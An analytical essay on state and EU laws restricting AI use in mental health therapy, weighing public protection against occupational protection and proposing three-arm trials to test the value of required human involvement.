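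The case for public protection is serious. Silverboard and Santana (2025), in *New Illinois Law Restricts Use of AI in Mental Health Therapy*, report that the Illinois law passed almost unanimously, at least partly in response to news stories about chatbots giving clients inaccurate and sometimes harmful advice. In January 2026, families settled five lawsuits alleging that chatbots had contributed to teenagers' suicides and mental health crises. Someone in distress will struggle to judge whether advice is good. Unlike a chatbot, a therapist also has a reason to be careful, because the state can take away their licence.

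On the other hand, the law has no exemption for an AI system that proves safe and effective. It does exempt religious counselling and support from people who have been through similar problems, neither of which requires clinical training. These exemptions are hard to explain if the law's only purpose was to protect an occupation from competition, or if its only purpose was safety. An occupation that only wanted to remove competitors might have tried to restrict clergy too, and a legislature that only cared about safety would have had to explain why it let untrained volunteers comfort suicidal people but prohibited a carefully tested machine from doing so.

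The way a rule changes with new evidence is a better guide than legislators' speeches to whether it is meant to protect the public or an occupation. A legislator can sincerely want to protect both patients and jobs. If good trials show that an AI does as well without the required person, a rule meant to protect the public should relax. If trials show instead that the person misses most of the AI's errors, the rule should get stricter about training, workload and performance. A rule meant to protect the occupation will stay as it is in the first case and has no need to get stricter in the second, because requiring a signature is enough to protect a job.

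The present rules already differ in how they would respond to such evidence.

| Rule | Who has to take part | What happens if an AI proves safe alone |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois therapy law | A licensed professional | Nothing, without a new law |
| Colorado therapy law | A licensed, registered or certified provider | The law exempts providers who use tools authorised by the federal drug regulator, if the tools carry a disclosure |
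| Utah chatbot law | Nobody, if the chatbot discloses that it is an AI | No proof needed |
| EU oversight rule | Competent people whom the user organisation chooses | Oversight continues, in proportion to the risk |

Colorado's exemption, described in National Law Review's *Colorado Joins Other State AI Leaders in Regulating the Use of AI*, comes closest to passing the test because companies can qualify for it with evidence. It will have limited value if the state's ban on health plans paying for AI therapy also covers authorised tools. The European rule allows no such exception, but it is hard to see as protection for an occupation, since an employer can give the job to almost anyone it trains. Illinois's law, as written, does worst. But its legislators wrote it in 2025, when they had little proof of safety to justify an exception, and it will be fairer to judge them once a company brings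 them a good trial.

Such trials would need three groups of patients: some treated by the AI alone, some by a professional alone, and some by the AI with a professional checking its work. Several states already allow AI to support prescribing in special programmes with defined human oversight, according to Legal 500's *The AI Doctor Will See You Now* (2026). These states could learn whether the doctor's involvement is worth requiring by recording each time a doctor changes the AI's recommendation and what happens to the patient.

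Whether these laws preserve the influence people get from holding information may depend on the kind of involvement they require. Illinois bars AI from therapeutic conversations, so therapists there still talk to their clients and keep learning things that no system has recorded. Someone whose only right is to approve treatment plans learns mostly what the system reports, and will probably find it harder each year to tell when the system is wrong.
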